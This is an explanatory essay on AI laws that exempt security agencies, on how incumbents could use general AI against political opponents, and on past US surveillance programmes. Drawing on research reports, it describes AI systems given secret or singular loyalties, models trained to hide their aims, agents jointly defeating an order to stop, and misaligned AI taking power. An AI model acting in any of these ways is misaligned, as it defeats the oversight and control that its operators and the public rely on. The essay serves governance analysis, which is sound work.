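# Governments exempt from limits on general AI, and the risk that incumbents use it against political opponents

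## What is exempt, and what counts as use against opponents

Laws and treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) commonly exempt the armed forces and the security services. Governments argue that national security is the state's own business, that the work needs secrecy, and that other law already covers the use of force. The exemption has higher stakes when it covers general AI (a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work and act on its own over long tasks) than when it covers tools that translate intercepted messages or sort satellite images. If a state limited general AI but exempted its own agencies, the incumbents (the people who hold executive power now and can lose it at an election) would have a capability that the law denies to opposition parties, newspapers, campaign groups and everyone else.

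The danger of exempting governments depends partly on whether the exemption lets an agency build, keep or use a general AI system. Existing law treats states quite differently than the proposals to stop general AI altogether do. The danger also depends on what counts as use against opponents, since a government that prosecutes an opposition politician for taking bribes may be abusing its power or doing its job.

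### General AI and tool AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) breaks general AI down into autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a broad range of tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive work). He wants governments to stop short of systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He would have developers build "Tool AI" instead, meaning systems that may be extremely capable but don't combine all three at that level. In practice, developers keep Tool AI narrow, or keep it from acting on its own, so that people direct each use. Examples include a program that finds tumours in scans and a chatbot that drafts a letter and then waits for the next instruction.

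Governments already use tool AI against critics, including narrow systems such as networks of face-recognition cameras. A limit on general AI would leave those tools in place. An exempt state would also have a system that can read the files, choose the leads and follow them up without an official directing each step.

Some proposals set a much higher threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system could fall far below that threshold and still do most office work and most of the work of a secret police. A ban on superintelligence is therefore not automatically a ban on general AI, and even one that bound every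 state could leave a government with very capable AI to misuse.

A rule on general AI, or an exemption from one, can apply to developing, possessing or using a system. Developing means training the model, which takes specialised chips, electricity and skilled staff. Possessing means holding a working copy, whether or not anybody runs it. Using means setting it to a task. Possession gets the least attention and probably deserves more. If a legislature lets an agency hold a general AI for cyber-defence but forbids its use in domestic politics, the agency can break the rule just by giving the system a different instruction. Breaking a ban on development takes longer, because the state still has to build the system. Scher and colleagues discuss this as "breakout time", the time a state would need to build superintelligence after deciding to flout an agreement. They suggest that it might be a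 decade or more if states scrapped existing AI chips and the supply chain behind them, but concede that it could be short if the chips stay, as they do under the draft.

### Exemptions in existing texts

The best-known exemption is in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems insofar as anyone, whether a ministry or a contractor, markets, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (July 2026 consolidated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). The European Commission's first draft exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law noted in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). Negotiators agreed on the wider version in the final stages of their talks, according to Verfassungsblog's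 *The AI Act National Security Exception*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left the wording unchanged.

The legislators gave their reasons for the exemption in recital 24, part of the preamble in the text from the Council of the EU. They considered public international law the better framework for military uses. For national security, they cited the EU treaties, which leave that field to the member states alone, and the operational needs of the work. The exemption depends on the purpose of a use, not the agency behind it. If police use a security service's system for law enforcement, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. If a supplier sells one system for both national security and law enforcement, the supplier must comply with the Act, but the security service can still use the system outside it. An ordinary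 commercial product is also exempt while an agency uses it for national security.

The agency using a system decides, in the first instance, which purpose that use serves. The Act prohibits systems that infer people's political opinions from biometric data such as their faces, as recital 30 explains. This prohibition binds a city police force but not a security service that runs the same software exclusively for national security, because the whole Act does not apply to that use. Other law may still prevent it. Verfassungsblog argues that the exemption contravenes earlier EU case law, that a future ruling might narrow it, and that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. A court might use that difficulty to bring an agency back under the Act, and an interior minister might use it to avoid the Act.

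These exclusions don't give governments a monopoly today, because the Act doesn't forbid anyone from having general AI. But together they could cover the whole life of a state system. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or is first used, except for testing in real-world conditions. This exclusion applies to companies as well as states. Possessing a system does not by itself create any duty, and Article 2(3) then excludes its use. If legislators copied this structure into a real limit on general AI, but kept the research exclusion only for state laboratories, governments would have a monopoly.

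The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, but it must conduct those activities consistently with international law, including human rights law, and "with respect for its democratic institutions and processes" (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention unconditionally.

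Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security provision a "blanket exemption". That overstates the wording, because the exemption requires the state to respect democratic processes, and a government that used AI to cripple its opposition would breach that condition. But the phrase seems about right for enforcement. The state need not apply the convention to exempt activities, including the oversight and accountability duties in Articles 8 and 9, so it checks its own compliance with the condition.

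The United Kingdom regulates AI through many separate laws, an arrangement that the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called "patchy and confused". The clearest exemption for its intelligence agencies is in the Data Protection Act 2018. *Scope and key definitions*, from the data protection regulator (the ICO), explains that the agencies fall outside the general data protection rules and under a separate regime, Part 4 of the Act. When national security requires it, section 110, in *Intelligence services processing* (2018), removes much of that regime too, including most of the data protection principles, the rights of the people whose data the agencies hold, and the duty to tell the regulator about a data breach. The agencies must still process data lawfully, but they can be exempted from the requirement to process it fairly and transparently.

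The UK government's factsheet *Intelligence services processing* (2018) describes the exemption as applying only as far as national security makes necessary, and gives the example of not tipping off a terrorist suspect. But a minister can decide what is necessary. The UK government's *Section 111 Data Protection Act 2018 Certificate of the Secretary of State* (2024), issued for MI5, the domestic security service, sets out the rule that a minister's certificate that national security requires the exemption is conclusive. A person directly affected by the certificate can appeal to a tribunal, but would first have to learn that their data was being processed, and the exemption removes the right to ask about this, among other rights.

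The campaign group Privacy International spent a year trying to find out what British agencies do with AI under these rules, and published its findings in November 2026, including the long article *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*. The agencies are exempt from freedom of information requests, so the group worked from leaked documents, procurement notices and speeches by agency heads, and extrapolated from police forces and foreign services. It concluded that the agencies are likely to be combining large quantities of personal data from public and private sources, and that their AI can likely gauge sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify intelligence targets. These conclusions are inferences, and in *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* the group itself describes the picture as murky. It documents what the agencies are able to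 do and what the law allows them to do, but this is not evidence that they have used AI against the government's opponents.

Privacy International's claims about the law are easier to check, because the law is public. The group found that agencies can escape safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the main statute on interception and bulk data, leaves serious gaps on AI. It also found that agencies that once used data to check on known threats can now use it to predict who might become one, a change it compares to moving from spearfishing to trawling. This matters for political opponents because an agency no longer needs a reason to single someone out before collecting their data. It can collect everyone's data first, including data that reveal political beliefs, and pick its targets afterwards.

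### Proposals to stop general AI

Most people who want to stop general AI do not want this exemption. Aguirre wants governments to impose four measures: accounting for the computing power behind AI systems, hard caps on that power for both training and operation, strict liability for the most dangerous systems, and regulation tiered by risk. His summary of the programme does not exempt armies or agencies, but it does not expressly bind state projects either. He wants national security establishments to make AI tools secure and trustworthy, as a source of defence and national power. He wants humanity as a whole, not companies and nations racing each other, to decide whether to build anything more autonomous later.

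Under Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence, and prevents everyone within its jurisdiction from doing so. Article I contains no exception for the state's armed forces. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a little below the scale of several near-frontier models of 2025, and requires monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, about $500,000 worth in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility. An Executive Council that starts with the United States and China oversees the system, and either country can veto the decisions of its technical body.

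The draft does leave a gap over who possesses existing general AI. It is meant to let people keep using existing AI, so it controls training and leaves the running of finished models largely alone. It limits further training of older models to 10^23 operations. If general AI below the level of superintelligence exists when the agreement takes effect, whoever has it can keep it. The government and the opposition are on equal terms if developers have released the system to the public, but the government has an advantage if only an agency or its contractor has a copy, even if no article exempts the agency.

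Scher and colleagues ask whether their plan would enable authoritarianism, and concede that a government could misuse its centralised AI infrastructure, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company will probably build superintelligence first, perhaps with government partners, and "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would then control it. They add that multilateral controls, narrowly drawn powers and transparency could reduce the risk of misuse. This is a fair comparison between a ban that binds everybody and an open race, but it doesn't cover a ban that exempts the state. For a country's opposition, such a ban may be worse than either, because the government would have the only general AI as well as the apparatus for tracking chips and researchers.

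The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, addresses the same worry under the heading *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* It replies that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology, have used it on chemical weapons, and would no more bring about totalitarianism with one more ban than they did with nuclear arms treaties. This addresses the fear of letting governments ban the technology, but not the fear that they will keep it for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares address that second fear in a footnote, where they say they advocate treaties "under which governments can’t build superintelligence, either".

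The EU's Act, the Council of Europe's convention and the UK's data protection law all exempt state security work. The draft agreement and the book's proposal would bind states, at least on superintelligence. Aguirre's summary exempts nobody, but it does not explicitly address state projects.

Whether a legislature would keep to that probably depends on why it wants the limit. Scher and colleagues want a halt chiefly because they expect superintelligence to escape human control. On that view, a government laboratory is as dangerous as a company's, and an exemption would defeat the purpose. But they also invite support from people with other worries, such as mass unemployment or terrorists with AI. Someone who wants to keep general AI away from terrorists has no particular reason to keep it away from the army. A larger coalition behind a limit would include more people who could accept an exemption,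 and the drafting history of Article 2(3) gives some idea of what happens when governments negotiate the wording.

### Political targeting

Political targeting is the use of state power against people because they lawfully oppose the incumbent. Applying this definition means asking whom the state chose, on what grounds, and for whose benefit.

The people targeted need not be politicians. They can be donors, reporters, lawyers, judges, or civil servants who refused an order. The test is usually whether the state acted because of something these people did that would have drawn the same response from anyone, or because of the side they are on. A benefit to the incumbent is weaker evidence, because almost any trouble for an opposition party provides one, including trouble the party brought on itself. It helps to separate the interest of the state from the interest of the people now running it.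 Stopping a foreign spy serves the next government as much as the current one, while learning the opposition's campaign plans helps only the people now in power.

The word "lawful" in the definition excludes violent opponents, such as a person who plans to bomb a ministry. But an incumbent with a majority can make ordinary opposition a crime, for example by banning criticism of the armed forces, and everyone prosecuted under the ban would then fall outside the definition too. It is therefore sensible to judge lawfulness by rights that the incumbent cannot rewrite alone, such as those in a constitution or a human rights treaty.

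A lawful investigation starts from suspected conduct and would continue whoever the suspect turned out to be. Backsliding is the gradual removal of checks on the executive by a government that came to office lawfully, for example by packing a court, rewriting the election rules, or putting a loyalist in charge of the broadcasting regulator. A self-coup, also called an executive coup, is an illegal seizure of full power by a leader already in office. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru carried one out in April 1992, when he dissolved the congress with the army's support. Backsliding and self-coups attack institutions, whereas political targeting is aimed at people. A government can do either without the other, for instance by targeting a few journalists while leaving institutions intact, but in practice each makes the other easier. Article 5 of the Council of Europe's convention makes roughly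 the same distinction. Its first paragraph covers the use of AI to undermine institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence, and its second protects individuals' participation in public debate.

### Three test cases

Suppose the police have real evidence that an opposition candidate took bribes. Investigating the candidate would target an opponent and help the incumbent, but those two facts do not make it political targeting. The grounds for the investigation suggest that it is legitimate if the evidence came from a source unrelated to politics, such as a bank's routine report, and if prosecutors bring similar cases against members of the governing party. Giving candidates immunity would be a bad rule because it would encourage criminals to stand for office.

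In a harder version of the case, a police agency sets a general AI to read the tax returns, messages and company records of every opposition candidate and nobody else. With enough records, it would find some real offences. The evidence and the charge against a candidate would then be sound, but the case would still be political targeting, because the agency chose whom to search by their politics before it had any evidence. An assessment therefore has to examine the state's reasons both for investigating someone and for charging them.

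The second case is a demonstration at which the police expect violence. Whether monitoring it is political targeting depends on whether the expectation rests on specific information, such as messages about bringing weapons, whether the police would watch a pro-government march on the same information, and what they do with the data afterwards. The marchers' opposition to the government does not by itself make the monitoring political targeting. Watching a square for an afternoon to stop assaults is policing, but if the police identify several thousand peaceful marchers by their faces and keep the list, they are recording who opposes the government, whatever their original reason.

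EU legislators acknowledged in recital 32 of the AI Act that live biometric identification in public places can discourage people from assembling. In recital 33, they restricted its use in law enforcement to listed situations, which include certain threats to life or physical safety. But these limits apply only while the operation counts as policing. If an interior ministry classes expected violence at a gathering as a threat to national security and hands the cameras to a security service, Article 2(3) can exempt the same operation from the Act.

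In the third case, the state applies valid laws correctly, but only to critics. Suppose 500 organisations make the same punishable error in their yearly accounts, and 50 of them criticise the government. The regulator has enough staff to impose 50 fines, and it fines the 50 critics. If it had chosen at random, it would have fined about five critics. Yet every organisation it fined had broken the law, the fines were the right size, and a judge who reviewed any one file would find nothing wrong.

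This is why "lawful use" is not a sufficient test for what a government may do with general AI. A contract that allows "any lawful use" would seem to allow all fifty fines, and that wording has already caused a dispute between an AI company and a government. Few people live or run an organisation without breaking some rule, and most used to be protected because nobody had the time to look for violations. A general AI could do that work. It could also make the choice of whom to fine look respectable, by searching for a neutral criterion, such as a certain size combined with a certain type of funding, that picks out nearly the same fifty.

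Selective enforcement is unlawful in many countries, so in principle a proper reading of "lawful use" already excludes it, but it is hard to prove. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant who alleges selective prosecution must produce some evidence that prosecutors spared others in a similar position before a court will order the government to open its files. In the example, those others are the 450 organisations that made the same error and paid nothing. Their names are in the regulator's records. If an ordinary regulator chooses whom to pursue, an auditor or a journalist may eventually obtain those names. But an intelligence agency with an exemption like the British one need not even tell people that it holds data about them, so a critic who suspects selective treatment has no similar cases to cite.

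## How general AI could free a leader from needing officials' cooperation

A regulator that fines only the government's critics needs staff to do it. Someone has to pull the fifty files and someone has to send the notices, and any of these people could object, stall or ring a newspaper. One of the main worries about governments with general AI is that a leader would no longer need them. The argument has four premises:

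1. Rulers need many people to carry out repression.
2. Some of those people refuse, work slowly or leak.
3. General AI can do their work.
4. The AI will not refuse or leak in their place.

If all four are true, a check on the government disappears. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, argues this at length.

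### Testing the premises

Rulers need soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers to keep the state functioning, which gives each of them a small share of its power. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson gave the example of a military regime in Ghana that ended up handing power back to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with its rule.

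A government that relies on people is limited because they may refuse to cooperate and because there may be too few of them. AI could end the shortage even if nobody's loyalty changed, and Forethought thinks this would make it much easier for leaders to use their existing legal powers fully.

The evidence that officials refuse is more mixed. Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check throughout history, but it doesn't count how often officials have refused, or how often their refusal stopped anything. Davidson's own account of military coups, which draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, gives a reason for doubt. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side, so they act on what they expect other soldiers to do. One common tactic is to gather the senior officers, announce that all of them have agreed to the coup,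 and rely on nobody objecting. If Singh is right, the check depends on what officials believe about their colleagues at least as much as on their consciences. It would be strong where everyone expects everyone else to refuse an illegal order, as Davidson thinks is true of the US armed forces, but elsewhere it could collapse within hours.

Language models can already do a good deal of officials' desk work, such as reading messages, comparing tax returns and drafting charges, but they can't arrest anyone. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, an October 2026 article by Jie (Jason) Lian, argues that "seeing is not enforcing" and that a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey, according to a summary on the Journal of Democracy's page on Lian. Forethought expects robots to be able to do the enforcing eventually. It cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour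 to run and could cost less than $1 once mass-produced, though it concedes that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

Even while a leader still needs police officers, automating the desk work behind their orders can make them less of a check on the leader's power. An officer with a valid warrant for one address can't tell that the software used to choose that address searched only the opposition's records. People can refuse an abusive order only if they know it is abusive, and the AI replaces the clerks who would have known.

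The AI also has to be more obedient than the officials it replaces. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because it thinks there will be pressure for AI systems to follow the law, especially in armies and ministries. Developers could train systems to refuse illegal orders even from the government that runs them, an approach called law-following AI. But leaders already have the authority to demand obedience, and a war or disaster could push them to deploy systems in a hurry. It is also hard to specify what an AI should do when a president and a court disagree about the law.

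Even if all four premises hold, some people could still refuse to cooperate. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, list officials, commanders, system operators and technology providers among those who decide whether to comply. They note that AI raises a state's capacity while making its leaders dependent on the systems and their suppliers. A leader who replaced 50,000 officials might come to depend on a few hundred engineers. One engineer could do more to stop an abuse than one official could, but a leader can vet, pay or threaten a few hundred people much more easily than 50,000. The check on the leader would therefore probably be much weaker, though it would not quite disappear.

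### What it takes to read everyone's messages

Suppose a security service wants to read everything that 10,000 activists write. If each sends 200 messages a day, the service has 2 million messages to read daily. A person who spends ten seconds on each gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the service needs about 694 readers, or about 970 if each works five days a week.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the million. At 50 tokens a message, the day's messages come to 100 million tokens, so each $1 in the price per million adds $100 to the day's bill. If a human reader cost the service $100 a day, people would be cheaper only if the price reached $694 per million tokens, and providers charge far less than that.

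The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, could have done this job without AI. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the archive that holds its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports about the same number of informers when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, up from an earlier estimate of 174,000, in a country of 16 million. Employees and informers together made up roughly one in 57 residents. The 694 readers would have been less than 1% of the full-time staff. These figures weaken the argument from cooperation, because they show that a regime determined to have a large secret police can find people willing to join it.

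AI makes more difference to a government that has no such force. An elected leader who tried to hire 694 people to read activists' messages would need a budget, offices and a recruitment drive, and some recruits would talk. AI also makes it feasible to read everybody's messages. If all 16 million East Germans had sent 200 messages a day, reading them would have taken 1.1 million people, about twelve times the Stasi's full-time staff. A language model would have to process 160 billion tokens a day, which would cost $160,000 at $1 per million tokens, an amount a rich state could afford.

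This calculation covers only the reading. The service must first get the messages, which requires a legal power, a cooperative phone company or a way around encryption. The AI will also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the activists' 2 million messages, and a person took ten minutes to check each of those messages, the checking would occupy about 417 people, more than half the staff that the AI was supposed to save. A second AI could do the checking, but both might make the same errors.

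Somebody also has to act on what surveillance finds. The Stasi opened people's mail, but it also broke into their flats, intimidated dissidents and disrupted opposition groups. Software that reads messages also can't report what a neighbour said in the kitchen, as an informer could.

### Loyalty and access

Cheap labour helps a leader repress people, but that labour won't necessarily help overthrow the constitution. Forethought therefore focuses on three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

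Singular loyalty is an AI system's obedience to one person or small group ahead of the law. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a popular president openly announces AI systems for the whole executive branch and demands that they put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let the programme go ahead. Davidson told AXRP that a leader could make a legal case for loyal military systems, because the US president is commander-in-chief and the framers of the Constitution made no provision for a robot army. He thinks the case would be shaky, since the framers plainly meant to limit the president's control over the military.

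An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to create one. That person could order one generation of AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next, until compromised systems reach the government or the army. By 2025, researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought judged this deception still basic and easy to detect. In Davidson's view, a coup could succeed even if only 10% of military systems secretly obeyed its leader, provided the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

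Incumbents have less use for AI that is secretly loyal to them, because they can demand loyalty openly, but they could still be harmed by AI that is secretly loyal to someone else. A security service that buys general AI from a contractor may not know whom the AI serves, and an exemption from the rules could exclude the outside auditors who might have discovered it.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable systems. Forethought expects it to result from rising costs, AI that speeds up the leading developer's own research, and governments centralising development for security reasons. A limit on general AI that exempted the state would create exclusive access by law. Forethought thinks a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had powerful AI, mainly because different groups could keep each other in check. Under the exemption, though, the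 opposition would have only tool AI and its own staff to counter the government's lawyers, strategists and propagandists.

Davidson thinks that AI systems loyal only to the leader could be enough on their own for an executive coup if the army had automated. Exclusive access to general AI is a less certain route by itself, and a leader who had it would probably first use it to work out how to get loyal systems installed.

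### The executive-coup scenario

Forethought describes how an incumbent might combine these advantages in a short scenario. It is an illustration and not a forecast, with no date or probability attached. It runs as follows:

1. The head of state moves all frontier AI development into a new government agency, citing national security.
2. This gives the leader exclusive personal access to a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis.
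3. The leader's party wins landslide victories through finely tuned messages and targeted influence campaigns.
4. The leader uses the AI to watch the population and to bring lawsuits selectively against opponents.
5. The AI carries out a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The leader blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers.
6. With great influence over public opinion and few checks left, the leader dissolves the legislature and installs a new governing body.

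Some of these steps are much easier to believe than others. A US congressional commission has already proposed centralised development, calling for a Manhattan Project for AI, and exempting governments from the limits would bring about much of that centralisation. The selective lawsuits don't require superhuman ability, since they use the same tactic as the fifty fines, but through the courts.

It is more doubtful that AI could win landslides for a leader. Davidson told AXRP that studies of AI persuasion had been surprising, including one in which AI comments on Reddit scored close to the top for persuasiveness, as far as Davidson could remember. But winning a national election is much harder than changing a stranger's mind on a forum, because the other side campaigns too and voters have their own experience of the government. Davidson also expected AI to learn political strategy later than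 coding or mathematics, because developers can't check a political plan quickly and automatically.

Replacing people with AI matters most for faking a foreign cyberattack. A team of human hackers would have to keep the secret for years, but if AI carried out the attack, the leader might be the only person who knew it was faked.

By contrast, Forethought's scenario in which a leader dissolves the legislature depends little on replacing anyone. It is a coup by conventional means, without AI soldiers. The leader succeeds because nobody mounts meaningful opposition, much like the officers in Singh's account who stay silent in a meeting. Human soldiers could still side with the legislature, and whether they did would depend on their expectations and loyalties, as it does now.

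The timing of the coup is also somewhat ambiguous. Davidson uses "executive coup" for the end of a long process in which a head of state removes one check after another, and gives Venezuela as the best example. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades and was widely considered authoritarian by 2020, but it is hard to name the day it changed. If a coup has to be an illegal seizure of full power, the dissolution of the legislature is the clearest candidate, and by then the opposition would have lost most of its means of resisting. An incumbent could also leave opponents with no realistic chance of winning through the surveillance and the lawsuits alone, without ever dissolving the legislature.

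### Consolidation and the narrow corridor

Sahoo and Shenk distinguish a coup from a quieter "authoritarian consolidation", in which the executive or the security services use AI to narrow political competition and accountability. They call consolidation "probably more plausible" than a coup. An incumbent can achieve it with obedient AI systems, without any group of AI agents acting on its own.

Sahoo and Shenk make this claim only in passing, in an appendix. Their paper's main result is about how AI agents with separately approved permissions can together defeat an order to stop a computing job, and they say plainly that it shows nothing about political outcomes. On how leaders consolidate power, they rely on earlier political science, which found that democracies now erode more often because leaders expand their own powers than because of classic coups. That is a good reason to take the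 claim seriously, though the part about AI is still a judgement. Forethought describes the same trend, counting more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and noting that coups have become less common in recent decades while concern about backsliding has grown.

Sahoo and Shenk warn that their own remedies, reliable ways to stop AI systems, strengthen whoever controls them. Where the incumbent already dominates the other institutions, those controls could make the security services' AI more obedient to the incumbent and harder for a court or legislature to check.

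*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes the stakes more generally, using the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Liberty survives in the corridor, where the state and society are roughly balanced in power. A state that grows too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses society, while one that grows too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that can't keep order or protect anyone's rights.

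The balance may not last, and technology has shifted it before. According to research cited by Bullock and colleagues, factory employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which strengthened ordinary people against elites and made democracy more likely. General AI could reverse this if it made workers and officials easier to do without. Forethought makes a similar point about taxes. Governments that rely on revenue from oil or other natural resources often become less accountable to their citizens, and a government that could raise most of its revenue from AI companies might too.

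Bullock and colleagues expect AI to make monitoring much cheaper, which could lead to "perfect enforcement" of rules that people now break every day. In 2022 the US road safety regulator recalled Tesla driving software because it rolled through stop signs, a behavior it had learned from human drivers. Human drivers are rarely punished for this at empty junctions, but the software made every violation visible. Perfect enforcement against everyone would be oppressive and unpopular with the government's own voters. Selective enforcement would avoid that unpopularity.

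AI could also help citizens to organise or to hide their activities from the state, and Bullock and colleagues worry that it might help them so much that the state can no longer govern. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, the political scientist Molly Roberts told Truex to expect something like social media, which people sometimes used to organise and sometimes to repress. A limit on general AI that exempts governments would lower the risk that the state becomes too weak to govern, but raise the risk that it becomes despotic.

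Civil servants who stall can obstruct a lawful government as easily as an abusive one, and Bullock and colleagues say one possible benefit of AI officials is that they would carry out the legislature's decisions more reliably. But AI officials would obey whoever controls the system. Bullock and colleagues expect very few people to end up making the decisions unless designers deliberately spread that control.

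### Unreliable and misaligned systems

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI is less useful to autocrats than most people assume. A government that uses AI to predict who is a threat has to choose the level of risk above which it will act. If it sets this threshold low, it punishes many innocent people and provokes a backlash, but if it sets it high, it misses real opponents. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", and say that neither more data nor better engineering will remove it, because credible threats are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and officials manipulate the figures.

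When threats are rare, even an accurate system can flag far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 16 million are planning a revolt, and a system identifies 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 plotters and about 160,000 innocent people.

Anastasopoulos and Lian describe cycles in China in which the government tightens control around sensitive moments, then abruptly loosens it. One of their examples is the "zero covid" policy. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. In November 2022, protesters across the country held up blank sheets of paper, and on December 7 the government announced a sweeping relaxation. The case shows a government that went too far and had to retreat, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because the overreach came from a policy and the officials who enforced it rigidly, rather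 than from a prediction system with a badly chosen threshold.

Repression can also degrade the data a government's AI learns from. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", which argues that people who fear punishment stop revealing what they think, so an AI trained on their words learns less. In Chinese data, AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, and the drop was larger during crises.

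These weaknesses matter most to a regime searching a whole population for hidden enemies. General AI might reduce them somewhat, since it can read a message in context and follow up a suspicion before anyone acts on it, but it can't read what people have decided not to write. The weaknesses matter much less to an incumbent who wants to hurt known opponents. Opposition candidates, donors and journalists work in public, so the government doesn't have to predict who they are. It also avoids false positives if it fines them for accounting errors they really made.

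The incumbent may not mind mistakes that mainly affect the other side's supporters and frighten them into silence. Backlash would still be a problem, as it was in China. But a government fears backlash partly because the police and the army might refuse to put down protests, and loyal AI would eventually reduce that worry. So the calibration dilemma is a serious obstacle to total control but a fairly small one to political targeting.

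Other sceptics doubt that a leader could rely on general AI. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its operators didn't intend, and nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent this. Such a system might work against the leader or take power for itself. In the interview with AXRP, Davidson says that the effect of this risk depends on what the leader believes. A leader who knows that an AI is misaligned would be unwise to give it control of a robot army, so wide awareness of the problem would deter some coup attempts. But a leader who wrongly trusts the AI could still use it to stage a coup, and then lose power to it. For the opposition, rule by the AI would be no better than an ordinary dictatorship and possibly much worse.

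Fear of misalignment may well keep some leaders from automating their soldiers, but it gives them little reason to stop using AI to read their opponents' messages. Handing an army to an AI is an enormous gamble on its loyalty. Having it read activists' messages or search the accounts of 500 organisations carries little risk, because staff can check a sample of the results, and an occasional wrong or disobedient answer does the government little harm.

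## How past governments turned surveillance powers on citizens

Intelligence agencies read citizens' messages for political reasons long before machines could. The fullest record of this comes from the United States. In January 1975, after press reports of illegal domestic spying, the Senate set up a select committee with subpoena powers to investigate the country's intelligence agencies, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Senator Frank Church chaired the committee, and its reports are still among the best evidence of how a democracy's security services behave with little outside oversight.

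### Four American programmes

The committee examined many programmes run by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts communications) and the Army. Four of the largest were these:

| Programme | Stated aim | Scale | Legal basis | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO (FBI, 1956–71) | Protect national security and prevent violence | 2,370 approved actions against five groups of targets | No statute | Hoover closed it after burglars leaked FBI files |
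| CHAOS (CIA, from 1967) | Find foreign contacts of American dissidents | 300,000 names in an index; files on about 7,200 Americans and over 100 groups | Presidential requests, despite a statute barring the CIA from internal security work | The CIA wound it down in 1973–74 |
| SHAMROCK (Army, then NSA, 1945–75) | Read foreign governments' coded telegrams | Millions of telegrams; in the last years analysts reviewed about 150,000 a month | Officials' assurances to the telegraph companies; no warrants | The defense secretary stopped it as the risk of exposure grew |
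| MINARET (NSA, 1969–73, formalising earlier watch lists) | Find foreign influence on protest and prevent unrest | About 1,200 American names from 1967 to 1973 | Requests from other agencies; no statute or warrants | The attorney general called it legally questionable |

COINTELPRO, short for counterintelligence program, did much more than watch people. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists three purposes for the program, which were protecting security, preventing violence, and maintaining the existing social and political order. A police force with the third purpose is very close to political targeting, whatever else it does. The targets were the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacist groups, Black nationalist groups, and the New Left, a loose movement of students and opponents of the Vietnam War.

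The tactics ranged from petty harassment to acts that could have got people killed. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes agents writing anonymous letters to break up marriages and sending demonstrators on long journeys to addresses where nobody was expecting them. Agents also obtained a protest leader's tax returns and tried to provoke an audit to keep the leader away from the Democratic convention. They told the head of a Chicago street gang that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, thinking he might retaliate. They sent Martin Luther King Jr. a recording from his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release it unless he killed himself.

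CHAOS began with a narrower aim, which was to find out for presidents whether foreign powers were behind the protests. In August 1967 the CIA set up a group to report on foreign contacts with American dissidents, according to *Special Operations Group*, a chapter of the Rockefeller Commission's report from a separate inquiry that President Gerald Ford ordered. It was hard to identify dissidents with foreign contacts without first collecting information on dissidents in general, and the CIA ended up with a computer index of 300,000 people.

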